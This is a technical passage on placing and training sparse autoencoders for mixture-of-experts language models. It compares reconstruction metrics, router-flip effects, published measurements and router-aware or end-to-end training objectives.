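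The size of the autoencoder's error often matters more than whether its placement protects one router from that error. In another invented example, a layer's output is 20% as long as the residual stream, and both have a mean of zero. An autoencoder that leaves 25% of the output's variance unexplained makes an error half as long as the output, or 10% as long as the stream. An autoencoder on the stream that leaves only 10% of the variance unexplained makes an error about 32% as long as the stream. The autoencoder on the layer's output therefore disturbs the next router's input about a third as much, even though it explains a smaller share of variance.

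Loss recovered has the opposite bias. Removing one layer's output usually damages the model far less than zeroing the whole stream. If removing the output raises the loss by 0.5 and zeroing the stream raises it by 8.0, an autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.05 scores 0.90 at the output and 0.994 on the stream. The loss increase and the flip rate can therefore show which location is better, but neither of the two biased metrics can.

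The research question may determine the location. An autoencoder on the experts' output contains no features of the router's input, so it cannot be used to explain why that router selected its experts. Lasy and colleagues wanted to explain this selection, so they used the residual stream. To study what the experts contribute, a researcher can use their output, which leaves fewer routers whose sensitivity could confound the test.

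### Dictionaries that depend on the routing

Autoencoders placed after a router can still be affected by flips in an earlier layer. *SAE Interprets MoE* gives a reason to expect this for the summed output. It defines an expert as *dominating* a feature if the expert supplies at least 20% of the feature's positive contributions, on average across a corpus. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62.1% of features have exactly one dominating expert and another 23.0% have two. If an earlier splice removes such an expert from the selected set, the features that depend on it should weaken or disappear. An evaluator who splices at two layers could then find different features at the second layer, even though the autoencoder there works as intended.

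In Bistras and Johnson's design, the available features depend on routing because only the selected experts' dictionaries are used. Each of the 128 dictionaries has 512 features, up to four of which can be active for a token. Eight experts therefore supply at most 32 active features. If the router swaps one expert for another, up to four of these are replaced, no matter how similar the two experts' outputs are. In a test with frozen routing, the evaluator has to replay the choice of both experts and dictionaries.

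Bistras and Johnson compared this design with three controls, each trained on ten million tokens with three random seeds. Two controls assign dictionaries by the router's ranking of the experts, so the highest-ranked expert always uses the first dictionary. The third keeps the original design but reshuffles which expert uses which dictionary for every sequence.

| What determines the dictionary | Features available per token | Variance explained, autoencoder | Variance explained, transcoder |
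|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank of the expert, large dictionaries | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank of the expert, small dictionaries | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Reshuffled identity | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

*Table 18. Published measurements at block 15 of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with no splice. From Bistras and Johnson.*

Knowing the expert's identity clearly helps, since even the control with 16 times as many available features explains less. Part of the advantage may come from the architecture, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, and knowing the expert narrows the search to those. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how large this part is. The reshuffled control also doesn't show what a flip would do to the main design, because the control's dictionaries had to learn every expert's outputs from the start.

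The scores in Table 18 are for each expert's weighted output separately, but the rest of the model receives their sum, so the loss could be better or worse than a score of 0.518 suggests. Suppose two experts have weighted outputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, each reconstruction has an error of length 0.5, and the means are zero. The variance explained is then 0.75 for the separate outputs. For the summed output, it is only 0.50 if the two errors point the same way, but if they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the reconstructed sum is exact. Gemma also normalises the routed output after summing it, which would correct the error if all eight reconstructions were too small by the same factor.

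### What published autoencoders report

None of the three autoencoder projects in Table 19 reports a loss increase or a flip rate.

| Source | Model and location | Features, and maximum active | Reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, residual stream at every layer | 32K with 50 active; 128K with 100 active | not reported |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, summed expert output at layers 4, 30 and 46 | 1,048,576 with 100 active | 12.6%, 25.1% and 7.6% of variance unexplained |
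| Bistras and Johnson | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, separate expert outputs at block 15 | 65,536 with 32 active | 48.2% of variance unexplained |

*Table 19. Published properties and measurements of autoencoders for mixture-of-experts models.*

*Qwen-Scope* has the widest coverage but publishes the least about accuracy. It evaluates its autoencoders on uses such as detecting toxic text and steering, and gives no reconstruction error for any model. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team steered a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by amplifying a feature for repetition, and used the resulting repetitive answers as examples of what to avoid. Endless repetition then fell much faster than with ordinary training. The same happened in two dense models, so the method can work without routing changes. We don't know whether routing changes contributed in the mixture-of-experts model, because *Qwen-Scope*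 includes no check of the routing.

The figures in *SAE Interprets MoE* are more useful for planning a test. Layer 46 has the smallest reconstruction error of the three layers and only two routers after it, so it should be the easiest place to measure a loss increase that is due mostly to the reconstruction error itself and little to changes in routing. Layer 30 has the largest error and 18 later routers. Layer 4 is harder to judge because it has half the unexplained variance of layer 30 but 44 later routers. The main text and the training appendix don't report the language model's loss with the reconstructions in place.

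Lasy and colleagues predicted routing using autoencoders for two other models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the summed feed-forward output of a small dense model and of a new routed design. They scored how readable the features were, which also requires no splice.

*SAE Interprets MoE* discards activations more than 20 times as long as the batch average from its training data, and *Qwen-Scope* also filters out extremely long ones. In two of *Qwen-Scope*'s dense models, these occur mostly at the first token of a text. An autoencoder that never trained on such activations may reconstruct them badly. If the evaluator splices the autoencoder in at the first token anyway, attention can carry the error to all later tokens and change their routing too. The test is worth running both with these extreme tokens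 replaced and with them intact.

### Training against router errors

All of these projects train mainly to reduce reconstruction error. Bistras and Johnson come closest to using the router, since they multiply each expert's error by its gate weight before squaring it. An expert with a weight of 0.08 then counts about a tenth as much as one with a weight of 0.25. This prioritizes experts that contribute a lot to the current layer but does not protect the directions that later routers depend on.

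The simplest objective that does so adds a penalty for errors in the router logits. For an autoencoder on the input to the mixture-of-experts layer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \bar{W} e\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the router's matrix after subtracting its average row, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula needs a router that is linear in its input, which Yoon and colleagues describe as standard in current open models.

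An alternative gives extra weight to all error inside the router row space:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{row}} = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert P e\rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 + (1+\lambda)\,\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2.$$

The two objectives differ because the router's matrix stretches some directions more than others. Suppose it multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.5. An error of 0.1 in each changes the logits by 0.30 and 0.05, so the logit penalty weights the first error 36 times as heavily as the second, while the row-space penalty weights them equally. Flips depend on changes in the logits, so the logit penalty is the better match.

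Either objective can reduce explained variance in exchange for more stable routing. Suppose one autoencoder has a squared error of 0.04 inside the row space and 0.06 outside it, and another has 0.01 inside and 0.11 outside. The first has the lower total squared error, 0.10 compared with 0.12. With the row-space penalty, the second has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. Its error vector inside the row space is half as long, which should reduce flips at that router, but the experts receive a less accurate input overall.

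Existing training code can use both objectives without changes to its loss function. For the logit penalty, one trains an ordinary autoencoder on $Mx$, where $M$ is a square matrix satisfying $M^\top M = I + \lambda\bar{W}^\top\bar{W}$. Its squared error equals $\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}$, and multiplying its reconstructions by $M^{-1}$ returns them to the original space. But on the residual stream, normalisation and sometimes attention come between the autoencoder and the router, so the training code has to run these steps and compare the resulting logits.

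A logit penalty spends much of its effort on tokens where no flip is likely. If a selected expert leads by 2.0, an error that cuts the lead to 1.0 is costly under the penalty but leaves the selected set unchanged. A penalty on the gaps between experts avoids this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\in S,\;j\notin S}\max\bigl(0,\;\min(c,\,r_i-r_j)-(\hat{r}_i-\hat{r}_j)\bigr).$$

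Here $r$ and $\hat{r}$ are the router logits from the original and the reconstruction, and $c$ is a chosen safety gap, say 0.10. A lead of 2.0 can shrink to 0.10 without penalty. Without the inner minimum, the autoencoder would reduce its penalty at near ties by widening an original lead of, for example, 0.04 to 0.10, which makes the model's choice look clearer than it was. The gap penalty does not measure changes in gate weights, which can be large even when the order stays the same.

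All three penalties protect only one router. They can be extended to later routers by adding those routers' row spaces, but this soon stops helping in a large model. The row spaces of the 48 routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B could fill the whole activation space, and penalizing error more heavily in every direction is close to using plain squared error. The approach is more promising for gpt-oss-20b, whose 24 routers, with 32 experts each, can depend on at most 744 directions. But the layers in between also transform the error before it reaches a later router, and a fixed set of directions does not account for this.

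Tests from related settings give some support to training on routing. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trains an image model's router towards a routing distribution provided by a pretrained dense model. Some of the quantisation studies discussed earlier also adjusted router scores towards the originals, and loss improved slightly. In both cases the training changed the router or its stored weights, whereas an autoencoder has to leave the router unchanged and correct the router's input using only a few active features.

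### What a router penalty can hide

A penalised autoencoder could reduce flips by using some of its features to adjust the router's scores. Adding a positive multiple of $w_i - w_j$ to the activation raises the score of expert $i$ relative to expert $j$, so a feature with that direction can correct a route without representing anything else. If eight of 50 active features did this, only 42 would be left to describe the activation.

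A router penalty can lower the loss under free routing while raising it under frozen routing. In an invented example with a clean loss of 2.50, an autoencoder trained on plain squared error has a free loss of 2.70 and a frozen loss of 2.58. With a strong router penalty, the free loss is 2.64 and the frozen loss is 2.61. The penalty lowers the usual spliced-in loss by 0.06, but reporting only that number would miss that the reconstruction is worse by 0.03 when the original experts run.

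Readability needs a separate test. Lasy and colleagues found that the features associated with a single expert tend to cover many unrelated topics. For each expert at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11.3 groups on average. A single shared topic would give one group, and random assignment would give about 16.6. A feature that meant "select this expert" would therefore be active on a mixture of topics and be hard to describe.

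Mankash and colleagues provide a way to measure this. A language model describes a feature from passages that strongly activate it, then tests the description on new passages. The score drops if the description fits other features equally well. The autoencoder for their dense model scored 0.489, and the one for their new design scored 0.556. An evaluator could compare scores before and after adding a router penalty, keeping the total number of features and the number active fixed.

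Features with good readability scores could still be signals to the router. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, GPT-5.5 judged that 86.7% of the sampled features dominated by one expert concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from other experts. A feature that only selected this expert could easily be described as "Java code" and pass the readability test. Checking whether the penalty has moved the features' directions closer to differences between router rows would help detect such cases.

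### Training on the model's output

End-to-end training measures the error at the end of the model. The autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation during training, and the objective is the average KL divergence between the unmodified predictions $p_t$ and the spliced predictions $q_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t\bigr).$$

In principle, this weights each direction by how much it affects the predictions, including through later routers. But the gradients used in training leave out the effect of changing experts. If the reconstruction causes a router to choose expert C instead of expert B, training may therefore adapt the reconstruction to C rather than bring B back.

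Freezing the routes during training keeps the right experts running, but then flips cost nothing. The autoencoder could reach a low frozen loss and still cause many flips once the routers choose freely. A combined objective addresses both problems:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t^{\text{frozen}}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t,\ell}\bigl\lVert \bar{r}_{t,\ell}-\bar{r}^{\,\text{frozen}}_{t,\ell}\bigr\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_t\lVert e_t\rVert^2,$$

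where $\bar{r}$ is a token's router logits minus their average, $\ell$ runs over the layers whose routers the splice can affect, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the ordinary reconstruction error. With the selected sets fixed, every term varies smoothly, so gradients can reduce all of them. The logits come from the frozen run itself, so they include errors that have passed through attention and other layers.

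If every router's top k in the frozen run still matches the set it was forced to use, the free run will be identical. The first router after the splice would select its original experts, so the second would receive the same input as in the frozen run, and so on through the model. Once one router's top k differs from its forced set, the two runs can diverge, and a free run is needed to see what follows.

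Training the autoencoder to match the model's outputs can hide a change in how the model computes them. The reconstruction might route tokens to different experts that happen to give similar predictions, in which case the divergence would be low but the flip rate high. It might also encode the information needed for the predictions differently from the original activation. Counting flips on text not used in training detects the first problem, and the reconstruction term limits the second.

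End-to-end training takes much more compute than ordinary training. *SAE Interprets MoE* stored activations in advance and kept only 512 per text, so each autoencoder could train on about 3.2 billion of them without running the language model again. End-to-end training needs whole texts, because attention uses the other tokens, and at layer 4 of Qwen3-30B-A3B each batch must pass forwards and backwards through 44 further layers. Training on squared error first and using the combined objective only for a short final stage would take less compute. The control is an autoencoder that instead continues the original training for the same number of tokens as the final stage, since more training may improve an autoencoder whatever the objective.
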